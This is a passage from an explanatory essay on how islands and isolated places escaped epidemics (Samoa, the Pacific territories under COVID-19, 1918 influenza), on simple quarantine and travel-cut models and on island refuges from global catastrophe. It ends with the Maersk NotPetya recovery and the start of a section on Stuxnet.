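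Other neighbours also did much better than Samoa. By 3 December, Tonga had 440 confirmed or suspected cases and Fiji had 15, and neither had any deaths. Samoa then ended its epidemic with a vaccination campaign that included a two-day national lockdown and house-to-house visits by mobile teams. Health workers vaccinated more than 187,000 people in a few weeks, raising coverage above 95%.

American Samoa had no vaccine during its deadly measles epidemic of 1911. Vaccination can protect a place without isolating it, but each new generation of children must be vaccinated. By January 2023, only 72% of American Samoa's six-year-olds had received both doses of the vaccine, according to Stefanos, Schatzman and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric Rash Illness Outbreak with Initial Positive Measles Immunoglobulin M Antibody Test*.

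### How long islands kept COVID-19 out

When COVID-19 began to spread in early 2020, there was no vaccine, and many Pacific governments closed their borders. *COVID-19 in the US-affiliated Pacific Islands* (Cash McGinley, Hancock and colleagues, 2023) covers six countries and territories until November 2022, and the table uses its counts of deaths and population. The vaccination figures for Palau and the Northern Mariana Islands come from *Patient Characteristics During Early Transmission of SARS-CoV-2, Palau, January 13–February 24, 2022* and *How the Commonwealth of the Northern Mariana Islands stalled COVID-19*.

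| Place | Border in 2020 | First major spread | Fully vaccinated | Deaths to November 2022 | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guam | Open, with quarantine | August 2020 | None at the time | 407 | 265 |
| Northern Mariana Islands | Open, with quarantine | October 2021 | 73% just before | 41 | 87 |
| Palau | Closed in March | January 2022 | 98% of those eligible at the time | 7 | 40 |
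| American Samoa | Closed in April | February 2022 | 85% by November 2022 | 34 | 68 |
| Federated States of Micronesia | Closed in March | July 2022 | 64–78%, depending on the state, by November 2022 | 58 | 56 |
| Marshall Islands | Closed in March | August 2022 | 63% by November 2022 | 17 | 29 |

The last three vaccination figures date from months after the virus arrived, so coverage when it arrived was probably somewhat lower. American Samoa had no community spread for 22 months after it closed, and the Marshall Islands had none for 29. Both avoided the original virus and the dangerous Delta variant, and their first outbreaks were of the more contagious Omicron variant.

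Independent Samoa also stayed free of community spread until March 2022. It officially recorded about 30 deaths in a population of roughly 200,000. Vanuatu reported its first community case on 4 March 2022 (Toa, Williams and colleagues, 2024, *High SARS-CoV-2 attack rates in areas with low detection after community transmission*).

These closures were never complete, because governments had to bring home residents who were stranded abroad. Travellers typically quarantined in Honolulu or Guam before they flew and again when they arrived, and were tested several times. In American Samoa, the Marshall Islands and Micronesia, the virus escaped from quarantine on arrival. In American Samoa and the Marshall Islands, travellers infected the staff who looked after them, much as dock workers at Accra had caught influenza from quarantined ships in 1918.

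Two of these outbreaks came after governments had removed the first of the two barriers, quarantine in Honolulu. American Samoa stopped requiring it in September 2021 and began finding more cases in its own quarantine facilities. Community spread followed in February 2022. The Marshall Islands dropped the requirement in June 2022 and had an outbreak in August. Omicron may have got through anyway, but each additional infected arrival was another chance for quarantine staff to catch it.

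Palau instead took the risk and ended mandatory quarantine in July 2021, after vaccinating 95% of its adults. Infected travellers began arriving in August, but the virus did not spread in the community until January 2022.

### Whether the closures saved lives

Guam had by far the highest death rate of the six, and its first large outbreak came before anyone there could be vaccinated. At Guam's rate, American Samoa would have lost about 130 people instead of 34. The comparison is somewhat biased in favour of late arrival, because deaths on Guam had been accumulating for two years before the virus spread in the Marshall Islands. But the late outbreaks were fast. In the Marshall Islands, weekly cases peaked at 13% of the population and the first surge lasted about two weeks, so most deaths from that surge would have occurred before the count ended.

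Omicron was probably less dangerous than Delta, which would make late outbreaks milder even without vaccination. On Guam, the Omicron surge had about six times as many weekly cases at its peak as the first surge, but only a little over half as many people in hospital. Vaccination, earlier infections and a milder virus could all have contributed.

Hong Kong's experience suggests that Omicron was still dangerous to people without protection. The city kept deaths very low in 2020 and 2021, then had a large Omicron epidemic in 2022 (Xin, Law and colleagues, 2025, *Comparison of excess deaths and laboratory-confirmed COVID-19 deaths*). Most of those who died were elderly and unvaccinated. Hong Kong had vaccines and had gained enough time to vaccinate these people, but many had not taken the shots.

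*Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) is the most extensive comparison of islands with other countries. It compares excess deaths in 193 countries, meaning deaths above the number expected from earlier years, adjusted for differences in age. In 2020 and 2021 the 48 island countries averaged 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, and the other 145 averaged 194. Five governments openly tried to exclude or eliminate the virus: Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. On average, these five places had slightly fewer deaths than expected.

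Among islands that completely banned foreign arrivals at some point, those with longer bans had fewer excess deaths. The correlation was −0.62, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Countries that were not islands showed no clear relationship. The speed of closure did not predict deaths in either group, perhaps because it was measured from 1 January 2020 rather than from the first local case.

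Islands may be richer, younger or more remote than other countries, and any of these differences, rather than their borders, could explain a low death rate. Boyd and colleagues adjusted for age, which addresses much of the concern about younger populations. They also adjusted for average income, and the relationship between long bans and fewer deaths remained.

The relationship weakened when the researchers adjusted for government corruption, which they could do for only 19 islands. In that group, the estimated effect of each extra day of closure fell by half and was no longer statistically significant, while islands with less corrupt governments tended to have fewer deaths. Honest and capable governments may have handled the whole pandemic better. But quarantines also depend on competent government, so adjusting for corruption may remove some of the effect the researchers were trying to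 measure. Nineteen islands are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The six Pacific countries with the longest bans all have an excess death rate of exactly zero. Six separate measurements would be unlikely to agree exactly, so modellers probably assumed that these countries had no excess deaths. That may be close to the truth, but it makes the relationship look stronger than the data can support. The nine islands that never imposed a complete ban also averaged fewer excess deaths than those with long bans, 28 per 100,000 compared with 42. The nine included Iceland and Barbados, which still tested or quarantined travellers. Some islands therefore did well without closing completely, but this does not show that closure was useless, because none of the nine was in the poorest third of countries.

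Remoteness alone does not explain the differences within the Pacific well. Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands are neighbours in the same island chain, but Guam's death rate was three times as high. Wealth does not explain them either, since Guam is much richer than the Marshall Islands. Marshallese people also had no special resistance to the disease. Cash McGinley and colleagues cite a study from early in the pandemic in which Marshallese people in Arkansas died of COVID-19 at 65 times the rate of white people in the same counties. Remoteness probably helped mainly by making it practical to control every arrival.

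The figures from Boyd and colleagues stop at the end of 2021, before many closed islands had their first outbreak, so we cannot tell from them whether closure only postponed deaths. New Zealand kept its strictest border controls until February 2022, and the virus then spread widely. *Estimating excess mortality during the Covid-19 pandemic in Aotearoa New Zealand* (Plank, Senanayake and Lyon, 2025) estimates that the country had 2,849 excess deaths from 2020 to 2023, or 2.0% more than expected. About 1,950 of these were in 2023. Many comparable countries had an excess close to 10%, which in New Zealand would have meant about 14,000 excess deaths.

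The New Zealand estimate has a plausible range of 0.5% to 3.3%, depending on how many deaths would have happened anyway. An earlier version gave 0.7%. The estimate rose because the 2023 census found fewer old people than officials had assumed, which lowered the number of expected deaths. Changing the earlier years used for comparison can also move the result from about 300 fewer deaths than expected to about 4,100 more. Even the highest estimate is around 3%, so New Zealand did not just postpone a toll like that of its peers.

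### The costs and when to reopen

Closing borders separated people from their homes and families. Palau began bringing residents back in June 2020, three months after it closed. American Samoa did not start until February 2021, and Chuuk, one of Micronesia's four states, waited until November 2021, 20 months after the border closed. Some of those stranded had gone abroad for medical treatment unavailable at home. Foreign specialists also could not come to train staff, although the islands were short of oxygen equipment and people who could use it.

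Bringing people home safely was expensive, since governments had to pay for hotel rooms, staff and repeated tests. Closure also stopped tourism, a major source of income on many islands. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border controls and economic growth, and concluded that strict controls may not do significant economic harm. Their measure is a poor test of this because it compares five-year averages, which smooth out much of a sudden one-year loss. Among the richest third of countries, those with long bans had weaker growth than the others. National averages also don't show how much individuals lost, such as a hotel worker who went without wages for two years.

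Whether closing was worthwhile depended largely on what the islands could do with the time they gained. Vaccines reached the US-affiliated islands in December 2020, nine months after most of the islands had closed, and effective drugs followed. In the Marshall Islands, health workers gave drugs to 42% of people with confirmed COVID-19, compared with 4% on Guam. Micronesia and the Marshall Islands had set up more than 70 centres where people could be tested and treated in one visit.

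Delay therefore helps most when a protective measure becomes available in the meantime and reaches the people at risk. After that, each extra month of closure is about as burdensome as before but saves fewer lives. Palau stopped quarantining travellers about a year before Micronesia planned to, and by November 2022 it had a lower death rate than Micronesia. The Marshall Islands stayed closed as long as Micronesia and had a lower death rate than Palau. The additional year therefore had no consistent benefit, although the small numbers of deaths make these rates unreliable.

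Pitcairn, with about 50 people, reopened on 31 March 2022 after vaccinating most of them. Some residents questioned the decision. In July two returning islanders tested negative on the ship and positive on shore later the same day, and they infected two others. *COVID-19 preparedness and response in the Pitcairn Islands* records that all four received antiviral drugs and none needed to go to hospital.

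## Models of border closure and plans for island refuges

The islands that kept influenza or COVID-19 out for longest mostly had few arrivals and quarantined nearly everyone who came. Short calculations show how much each factor helped, and why the same measures can protect an island with few arrivals but only delay an epidemic on one with many.

### The chance of escape

Suppose that n infectious people would reach an island over a whole pandemic if nobody stopped them. Quarantine stops a share q of them, so on average n(1 − q) get in. If each of those has a probability p of starting an outbreak, the average number of outbreaks is n(1 − q)p. As long as the arrivals are independent of one another, the number of outbreaks roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes rare and unconnected events. The chance of having no outbreak at all is then about

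exp(−n(1 − q)p).

The value of p is below one because some infected people infect nobody. In a simple model of early spread, p is 1 − 1/R₀. The table uses 0.5, the value when R₀ is 2.

| Infectious travellers (n) | Share stopped by quarantine (q) | Chance of escape |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 0.7% |
| 10 | 95% | 78% |
| 10 | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 0.7% |

Raising q from 95% to 99% cuts the number of infectious people who get in by four-fifths, but heavier traffic can cancel that gain. If a hundred times as many infectious travellers arrive, an island that stops 99% of them lets in as many as would have entered before without any quarantine. *Small islands and pandemic influenza* (Eichner, Schwehm and colleagues, 2009) reports that Pago Pago received 65 ships from overseas in 1913, whereas 72,800 travellers arrived in American Samoa in 2006. A quarantine as good as Governor Poyer's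 would therefore protect the territory much less today.

The formula can be too pessimistic, because infected people often arrive together. At Apia, one doctor's decision let in at least six sick passengers. Suppose ten ships each bring ten infectious people, and officials have a 95% chance of holding each ship and otherwise admit it unchecked. The formula gives the island an 8% chance of escape, as if officials had judged each of the hundred people separately. But there is a 60% chance that officials hold all ten ships, in which case the island escapes.

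It can also be too optimistic if someone uses the value of q from the first weeks of a quarantine. Gunnison's residents lost patience after two months, and American Samoa dropped one of its two COVID-19 quarantines after a year and a half. q should be the average over everyone who arrives, including those who come after people have tired of the rules.

### How much time a travel cut buys

While an epidemic abroad grows exponentially at a rate r, the number of infectious people travelling each day grows at the same rate. Cutting travel by a share c leaves 1 − c of them. The daily number returns to its old level once the epidemic abroad has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − c). If this takes a time T, then e^(rT) = 1/(1 − c), and so

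delay = ln(1/(1 − c)) / r.

If cases double every three days, the growth rate r is ln 2 divided by 3, or about 0.23 per day. A 90% cut in travel then delays the epidemic by about 10 days, and a 99% cut delays it by about 20. Each further tenfold reduction adds only another 10 days. Eichner and colleagues cite a similar result from other modellers, who calculated that a 99% cut would delay an epidemic by about three weeks if R₀ was about 2.

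Quarantine also delays an epidemic by reducing the number of infectious people who get in. Stopping 99% of them gains 20 days, and combining that with a 99% cut in travel gains 40. A government that waits to close its border gains less time, because the number of infectious people who have already arrived doubles every three days.

Australia's quarantine gained about three months in 1918, much longer than 20 days. The delay formula applies only while the epidemic abroad is growing. Once it peaks, fewer infected people travel, so an island that has avoided an outbreak until then has a good chance of missing that wave entirely. Busy islands rarely avoid an outbreak that long, because they have so many arrivals that some infection gets through before the peak. On a quiet island, the expected number of outbreaks over the whole wave may be below one, so a cut in travel that would delay an outbreak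 on a busy island by three weeks might keep the infection out altogether.

### Seventeen Pacific islands

Eichner and colleagues used actual traveller numbers to calculate the chance that each of 17 Pacific island countries and territories would escape pandemic influenza. They assumed a single wave lasting less than a year, with R₀ between 1.5 and 3. They also assumed that half of moderately sick people and a tenth of severely sick people would still travel. The islands' only protection would be a cut in travel from the start of the pandemic to its end, with no screening, quarantine, drugs or vaccines.

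They tested cuts in travel of 79% and 99%. The first matched the fall in travel between Hong Kong and the United States during the SARS epidemic of 2003, which happened mostly because people chose not to go. The second represented a government that allowed only essential journeys. The table gives their results for eight of the islands.

| Place | Travellers per year | Chance of escape: 99% cut, R₀ = 1.5 | 99% cut, R₀ = 3 | 79% cut, R₀ = 1.5 |
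|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 1,130 | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Niue | 4,588 | 92% | 76% | 18% |
| Marshall Islands | 9,173 | 85% | 57% | 3% |
| Federated States of Micronesia | 18,958 | 71% | 32% | Under 1% |
| Tonga | 63,451 | 32% | 2% | Under 1% |
| American Samoa | 72,800 | 27% | 1% | Under 1% |
| Samoa | 196,627 | 3% | Under 1% | Under 1% |
| Fiji | 596,084 | Under 1% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

With a 99% cut in travel, only six of the 17 would probably escape even the least contagious strain. If people just chose to travel less, only Tuvalu would probably escape.

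To have an even chance of escaping the pandemic, an island could admit no more than 380 travellers over its whole course if R₀ was 1.5, or 115 if R₀ was 3. In simple epidemic models, raising R₀ from 1.5 to 3 increases the share of people abroad who catch the infection from 58% to 94% and doubles the chance that each infected arrival starts an outbreak. Together, these effects make each traveller about three times as likely to start an outbreak, which explains most of the fall from 380 to 115.

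The results follow the exponential formula closely, so each additional 380 travellers halves the chance of escape when R₀ is 1.5. Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that governments may want much better odds than 50%. For a 95% chance of escape, the formula gives a limit of about 28 travellers at an R₀ of 1.5 and about eight at an R₀ of 3. Few countries could keep to such a limit for a year, because they have to bring home their own residents.

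Checking travellers for symptoms would help only a little, because in the model nearly 75% of infected travellers have no symptoms when they arrive. Stopping everyone who did have symptoms would raise Tonga's chance from 32% to 46%.

Some of the assumptions make these chances too low and others make them too high. Countries with an epidemic might stop sick people from leaving, which would help the islands. But many of the travel figures left out returning citizens or people who came by sea, so the true number of travellers was higher. Assuming that the cut starts immediately also makes the chances too high, because a government has to notice a pandemic before it can respond.

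### How long to hold travellers

Most islands need to quarantine arrivals as well as reduce travel. *Quarantine for pandemic influenza control at the borders of small island nations* (Nishiura, Wilson and Baker, 2009) calculates how long that quarantine should last. It models an island that learns of a pandemic and admits 20 more aircraft, carrying 8,000 people in total, before closing its airports. Everyone on board is quarantined.

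Influenza is awkward to quarantine because, on their figures, a third of infected people never develop symptoms. Staff can isolate the others when they fall ill, but can only wait for the remaining third to stop being infectious. The effectiveness of quarantine, meaning the share of infected people whom it keeps from entering the community while infectious, simplifies to

effectiveness = 1 − (1 − G)(1 − αF).

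Here α is the share of infected people who develop symptoms (two-thirds), F is the share of those people whose symptoms appear by the end of quarantine, and G is the probability that an infected person is no longer infectious by then. An infected person can carry the infection through quarantine only if they are still infectious and have shown no symptoms.

Based on data from seasonal influenza, quarantine is 95% effective after 4.7 days and 99% effective after 8.6 days. A rapid test that detects 69% of infections shortens these times to 2.6 and 5.7 days. An estimate based only on how long symptoms take to appear would put 95% effectiveness at 2.7 days, which is too short because it ignores people who never have symptoms.

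On the same figures, the five-day quarantine at Pago Pago in 1918 would have been about 96% effective, Australia's seven days about 98%, and Gunnison's original two days only about 74%. The real figures were probably lower, because Nishiura and colleagues assumed that staff would notice every case with symptoms and that nobody would catch influenza in quarantine, though a passenger on a crowded ship could catch it on the last day. They also assumed that all travellers were infected at the moment of arrival, which lowers the estimates, since most would have caught it earlier and had less time left to infect others.

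Nishiura and colleagues recommend nine days of quarantine, or six with testing. In their simulations, quarantine of nearly nine days usually prevented any further infections, even when 800 of the 8,000 travellers were infected. This result looks too optimistic, because the calculation seems to allow for fading infectiousness twice. It counts only the people who are still infectious on release, and then reduces the number of others they infect because their infectiousness has faded.

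The escape formula gives a more worrying result. For the R₀ of 1.67 that Nishiura and colleagues used, p is about 0.4. If 800 infected people arrive and quarantine is 99% effective, the island has a 4% chance of escape. If 80 arrive, the chance is 73%.

A quarantine therefore works much better after a large cut in travel. If Fiji cut travel by 99% and did nothing else, its chance of escaping a strain with an R₀ of 1.5 would be close to zero. Adding a 95% effective quarantine would raise it to about 58%, and a 99% effective one would raise it to about 90%. For Tonga, a 95% effective quarantine would raise the chance from 32% to about 94%. These figures combine the results of the two papers and assume the quarantine works perfectly for a year, so they are upper limits.

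A government could also try to stop travel completely. According to *Nonpharmaceutical Measures for Pandemic Influenza in Nonhealthcare Settings*, a review of travel restrictions, this is unlikely to be feasible even on isolated islands, because they import food and medical supplies. Several Pacific governments nevertheless kept ordinary travellers out for about two years during COVID-19. Eichner and colleagues suggest that some islands could replace imported food by fishing more and eating crops they normally export.

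*Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats* models border closure for New Zealand and concludes that it is a reasonable option for a severe pandemic, but that even well-organised governments should expect a fairly high chance of closing too late or failing to keep the infection out. A temporary closure could still give them time to prepare hospitals and vaccinate essential staff.

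### Ranking countries as refuges for humanity

Islands in these models protect their own residents from a pandemic that most of the world survives. Some researchers want refuges for a pandemic so deadly that the survivors would have to rebuild civilisation.

Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, ranked 20 independent island states. They considered only countries with more than 250,000 people and no land border or bridge to another country. According to the University of Otago, where Wilson works, they excluded smaller populations because larger ones would be more likely to restart a technological civilisation. They scored each country from 0 to 1 on its population, location, resources and society.

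Australia scored highest, at 0.71, ahead of New Zealand at 0.68 and Iceland at 0.64, ScienceAlert reported. All the others, including Japan, Cuba and Fiji, scored below 0.50. Australia did well because it produces much more food and energy than it uses. Several other countries scored lower because they relied on imported energy or were politically unstable. *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* (2021) repeated the scoring with 14 measures and results from the early months of COVID-19. The same three countries led, with scores of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.58.

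These scores are averages, not probabilities of survival. Strength in one area can offset weakness in another, even though plentiful food would not protect a country whose border lets infection in. Australia has many international airports and only delayed influenza in 1918, while Tasmania kept it out for seven months longer. Boyd and Wilson acknowledge that they did not assess how quickly each country could close its borders, or whether a large island within a country, such as Tasmania, would be a better choice. They also did not know how residents would feel about their country becoming a refuge for humanity.

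Even the leading countries depend on trade. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, found that New Zealand could feed itself in a severe catastrophe but had an insecure energy supply and could not make some essential parts. Without preparation, failures in these systems could cause society to break down quickly. A deadly pandemic could also cut off trade, even if the virus never reached New Zealand.

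*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) compared countries' resilience to pandemics, loss of sunlight and the collapse of infrastructure. The review covered 152 documents and found no country that was resilient to everything. Australia did best overall, and only Australia, New Zealand and Japan had evidence of resilience in all three categories.

Jehn and colleagues built this comparison by counting how often documents described a country as resilient, or as having features linked to resilience. Countries that researchers have studied a lot, such as New Zealand, therefore appear more often. They say their results are illustrative and not a definitive ranking. Their more useful finding is that preparations for different disasters can conflict. Remoteness makes it easier to keep out a virus but harder to get help when the power grid fails. A large industrial base can produce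 emergency food, but usually depends on digital systems and long supply chains.

### Remote islands and built shelters

In *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Turchin and Green looked for much smaller and more remote places. Their ideal refuge is thousands of kilometres from large settlements, preferably has no airport, and has between 100 and 1,000 residents. It also needs fertile land, energy, a harbour and hills high enough for residents to escape a tsunami.

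A comparison of 15 possible refuges describes the Kerguelen Islands, a French territory in the southern Indian Ocean, as one of the most suitable. About 45 people live there, at a research station. The islands are 3,000 kilometres from Réunion, and the round trip by ship takes 28 days, so the journey out serves as a quarantine. They have fresh water, edible plants and some 3,000 sheep, but no large trees, so survivors without stored materials might never be able to build a ship and leave.

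Birds could also bring infections to very remote islands, even if the harbours were closed. Turchin and Green point out that many of these islands have large populations of migratory birds, which could carry bird flu.

A built shelter can provide more complete isolation. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes refuges cut off from the Earth's surface, located underground, underwater or in space. People would live in them all the time, because nobody can predict when a catastrophe will come. Each refuge would be secret, produce its own food, monitor the outside world and hold enough people to repopulate it.

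Such places are difficult to run. Stored food takes up a lot of room, and growing plants may require a connection to the surface. Baum and colleagues therefore suggest making food chemically, which uses less energy but may be unpleasant to eat. An underground refuge would overheat unless pipes carried the heat into rock, groundwater or ice. A refuge in space would be extremely expensive, though governments could reduce the cost by adding it to missions they already planned.

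Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, doubts that specially built refuges would make much difference. Building one is worthwhile only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive, and they can then help civilisation recover in a way that survivors elsewhere could not. Most disasters would not meet all these conditions. Some, including runaway AI in Beckstead's view, would probably destroy the refuge too, while others would leave so many survivors that nobody would need it.

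Beckstead thinks people in a refuge could plausibly be the sole survivors in only two cases, an engineered pandemic and a nuclear weapon designed to spread long-lasting radiation. Even in a pandemic, other people would probably survive without a purpose-built refuge. The United States had 59 nuclear submarines in 2014, each typically with more than 100 crew and able to stay underwater for over 90 days. Switzerland has bunker space for its whole population, stocked with four and a half months of food. More than 100 largely uncontacted peoples do not depend on the rest of the world's technology.

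Turchin and Green reply that even a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of human survival would be worth considering. Beckstead notes that refuges would be a poor way to save lives if we count only people alive today, but could look much better if we also count the future generations that would otherwise never exist. Beckstead also suspects that ordinary work to prevent pandemics and nuclear war would reduce the danger more than refuges would.

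Newer proposals would protect people where they already live. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, the head of biosecurity at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described one such plan in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. It relies largely on physical defences that work against any pathogen, which would buy time to develop medical treatments. In his team's judgement, the plan could reduce the risk from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half.

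RAND, an American research organisation, has analysed several defences of this kind. It recommends stockpiling enough reusable respirators for essential workers and equipment to clean the air in their workplaces. It also considers safe zones that use fully enclosed suits and pressurised shelters. Fans keep the pressure inside the shelters higher than outside, so air leaks out through any gaps and fresh air enters only through filters. These measures would protect the people who run power and water systems, whom a distant island refuge could not help.

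Matt Boyd, who co-wrote the island rankings, argues that islands could keep a pandemic out, a step that people on continents overlook between preventing a pandemic and fighting it with technology. Islands have a practical advantage because they already have homes, farms and governments. The two approaches could also work together, since respirators and cleaner air would help quarantine staff, who infected their communities in several of the COVID-19 outbreaks.

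### From past refuges to human survival

The 1918 pandemic never threatened humanity with extinction. Even if 100 million people died, that was about one person in 15 to 20 worldwide. The refuges saved some of their own residents, but people elsewhere did not depend on them to survive. Treating the refuges as evidence about human extinction assumes that a far deadlier pandemic would also miss some places.

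Pandemics have repeatedly left some places untouched. Iceland avoided the Black Death for half a century, several Pacific islands and Alaskan villages escaped the 1918 pandemic, and Tokelau may have kept out the influenza of 2009. The reasons varied, and included few ships, strict quarantine and luck. A new pathogen would have to overcome all of these protections to reach everyone.

The number of isolated groups strengthens this argument. If 100 groups each had an independent 5% chance of escape, the probability that at least one would escape is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. Beckstead also cites the immunologist Peter Doherty, who thinks a pandemic is unlikely to wipe out humanity because people survived smallpox, tuberculosis and plague without modern science.

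The calculation depends heavily on the groups' chances being independent. That is fairly reasonable for a natural infection that spreads from person to person, because a ship reaching one island does not usually make it more likely that a ship will reach another. The assumption fails if someone tries to infect everyone. Beckstead imagines an attacker spraying a pathogen from aircraft over remote peoples, or engineering one that animals carry. The University of Otago quotes Boyd describing a worst case in which several engineered organisms are released at once. Having 100 groups would add little safety if one cause could reach them all.

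An attacker would find it difficult to reach every isolated group, because many are small, scattered and hard to locate, and humanity would survive if the attacker missed even one. But the attacker would not need to reach them all in person if the organism could spread through wildlife, soil or dust. The 1918 pandemic is no test of this danger, because people carried influenza from place to place and a guard could stop them.

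Travel has also made natural escapes less likely. Wood, Zamani and colleagues (2007), in *Effects of Internal Border Control on Spread of Pandemic Influenza*, report 763 million international tourist arrivals in 2004, 43% of them by air. A plane, unlike a ship on a long voyage, can deliver an infected passenger before symptoms appear. Governments can stop passenger flights much faster than they could once recall ships, but only after someone has recognised the threat.

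A pathogen that took a long time to cause symptoms would make this even harder. Nishiura and colleagues warn that their quarantine would be less effective if a new strain had a longer incubation period or kept people infectious for longer. If every stage of the infection lasted ten times as long, a 99% effective quarantine would take 86 days instead of 8.6. The infection could also reach most countries before anyone knew to close a border. An engineered pathogen released in many cities would have a similar effect, because no government would have a period when the danger was only abroad.

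Most past escapes were also temporary, and the delay was valuable partly because the rest of the world kept functioning. Closed islands received COVID-19 vaccines that other countries had developed and made. After a pandemic that destroyed those countries, a refuge would have to develop its own vaccine or wait for the pathogen to disappear. A virus that infected only humans might die out once few people were left to infect, but one that persisted in animals could remain a danger for as long as the refuge lasted.

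Survival would not guarantee recovery either. Beckstead discusses an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that 100 people could not support industry and perhaps not even farming. They might have to begin as hunter-gatherers and return to farming, then industry, as their numbers grew. Hanson therefore suggests stocking a refuge with people who already live by hunting or subsistence farming. Jason Matheny, who also supports refuges, is more hopeful. He notes that fewer than 100 founders populated the Americas and Polynesia. But he expects repopulating the Earth from such a group would take thousands of years.

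The survivors' descendants might also never rebuild an industrial society. Beckstead cites the historian Joel Mokyr's view that modern technology depended on an unusual scientific and industrial culture that arose in Europe and might never have arisen elsewhere. If so, uncontacted peoples could preserve the human species without restoring anything like present civilisation.

A whole country would have much better prospects. Turchin and Green think that New Zealand alone could maintain technology at about a mid-20th-century level, without an advanced computer industry, and repopulate the world in several centuries. This is speculation, and it assumes that New Zealand could cope without imports. The country would also have to keep the infection out, which would be far harder than on Kerguelen because New Zealand has more than five million people and many airports.

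## Offline machines during computer worm outbreaks

A worm can spread through a company's whole network in minutes, so a computer may need to be offline for only a few hours to escape it, while an island may have to keep an infection out for months. When a worm spread through one company's network this way in June 2017, one server survived because its power was off.

### Maersk's surviving server

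Hackers believed to work for Russian military intelligence aimed the NotPetya worm at Ukraine. The worm permanently scrambled the data on Windows computers and displayed a fake ransom demand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) records about $10 billion in damage and infections in at least 65 countries, with three-quarters of the reported infections in Ukraine.

The worm was hidden in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. Maersk, the world's largest container shipping company, ran the program on a server in Ukraine. The server received the update on 22 June, but nothing visible happened until 27 June, when the worm spread through Maersk's global network in seven minutes.

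Staff then disconnected the network, but far too late. Disconnecting it took about two hours, according to *NotPetya*, a Columbia University case study (Steinberg, Stepan and Neary, 2021). Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, recalled six to eight hours in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk's Former CISO*. When his team checked the 3,492 computers in the Copenhagen office, eight still worked. Across the company, Maersk had to replace 49,000 computers and 3,500 of its 6,200 servers. Seventeen of its 76 port terminals had trouble running their cranes and gates.

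Maersk's worst loss was about 150 domain controllers, the servers that stored the directory of users and machines and managed who could use what. Maersk had set them up so that each could be restored from the others, so it had no separate copy of the directory. That would have worked if only a few had failed, but the worm destroyed every one it could reach. Maersk had backups of most of its other servers but could not easily use them without the directory.

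After telephoning hundreds of offices, the recovery team found one intact domain controller in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Steinberg and colleagues, who rely heavily on reporting in the magazine WIRED, write that the local internet connection was too slow to send the data. An employee carried the data to Nigeria and gave it to a colleague, who flew with it to Britain.

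Maersk's own executives said the server was in Lagos, Nigeria. Banks described a 48-hour power cut there and a company jet that collected the hard drive. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief in 2018, also named Lagos, according to Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*. Banks led the recovery, so Lagos may well be right, and the handover in Nigeria could explain why accounts of the location differ. In all the accounts, a power cut saved the server.

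Maersk needed nine days to restore the directory. Its chairman said it reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, a job that would normally take six months (Supply Chain Dive). Global applications were back after 13 days. Estimates of the time to full recovery range from several weeks to three months, partly because people define "full" differently.

The cost is also disputed. Maersk told investors in November 2017 that the attack had reduced its profit by $250 million to $300 million (Walker, 2017, *Maersk Slides to 3Q Net Loss After Booking Impairment Charge*). In 2019 Banks put the cost at $350 million, and in 2025 he put it at $700 million. The first estimate is the safest because Maersk published it in its financial results within months of the attack.

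### How much the power cut mattered

Powell told a shipping conference that Maersk could recover only because of the offline server, and that "we were lucky", according to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*. Banks claimed only that the server saved up to four weeks. Banks's account is more believable, because Maersk could presumably have rebuilt its directory by hand, and Powell had not yet joined the company at the time of the attack. A four-week delay would still have been very expensive, since Maersk's shipping volume fell by about 20% during the ten days of reinstallation, while employees took bookings on paper and by WhatsApp.

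The server was a refuge by accident, but such accidents are not very rare. If each of 150 servers is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is offline when a worm strikes is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 78%. If each is offline only 0.1% of the time, the chance falls to 14%. Maersk's odds were better because it had offices in places with frequent power cuts. A company with perfectly reliable electricity would have had no such refuge unless it had deliberately kept a copy offline.

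One survivor was enough because people can copy data perfectly in hours. An island with one survivor is lost.

Some machines escaped infection even while connected, like people with immunity. NotPetya could not infect Maersk's mainframes or Linux computers, which did not run Windows. Because these machines and the central data storage survived, Maersk could recover from backups.

Barriers inside the network would also have helped. *Moving Fast and Breaking Things* (2019) argues that if Maersk had separated its national offices' networks from one another, only the Ukrainian office would have suffered. In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, Banks says he thinks stricter limits on administrators' accounts would have cut the number of infected machines from 55,000 to 400 or 500. An administrator had logged on to the infected server the day before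 the attack, and the worm stole that administrator's credentials. Banks's figure is a guess, but Maersk later had some evidence for a similar approach. When a related worm infected an employee's computer in Russia, automatic defences disconnected the computer, and no other Maersk device was infected.

### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet, a worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, was built to reach computers that were not on the internet, whereas NotPetya did not target Maersk's offline server. Stuxnet's target was the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and most experts believe that the United States and Israel created it.

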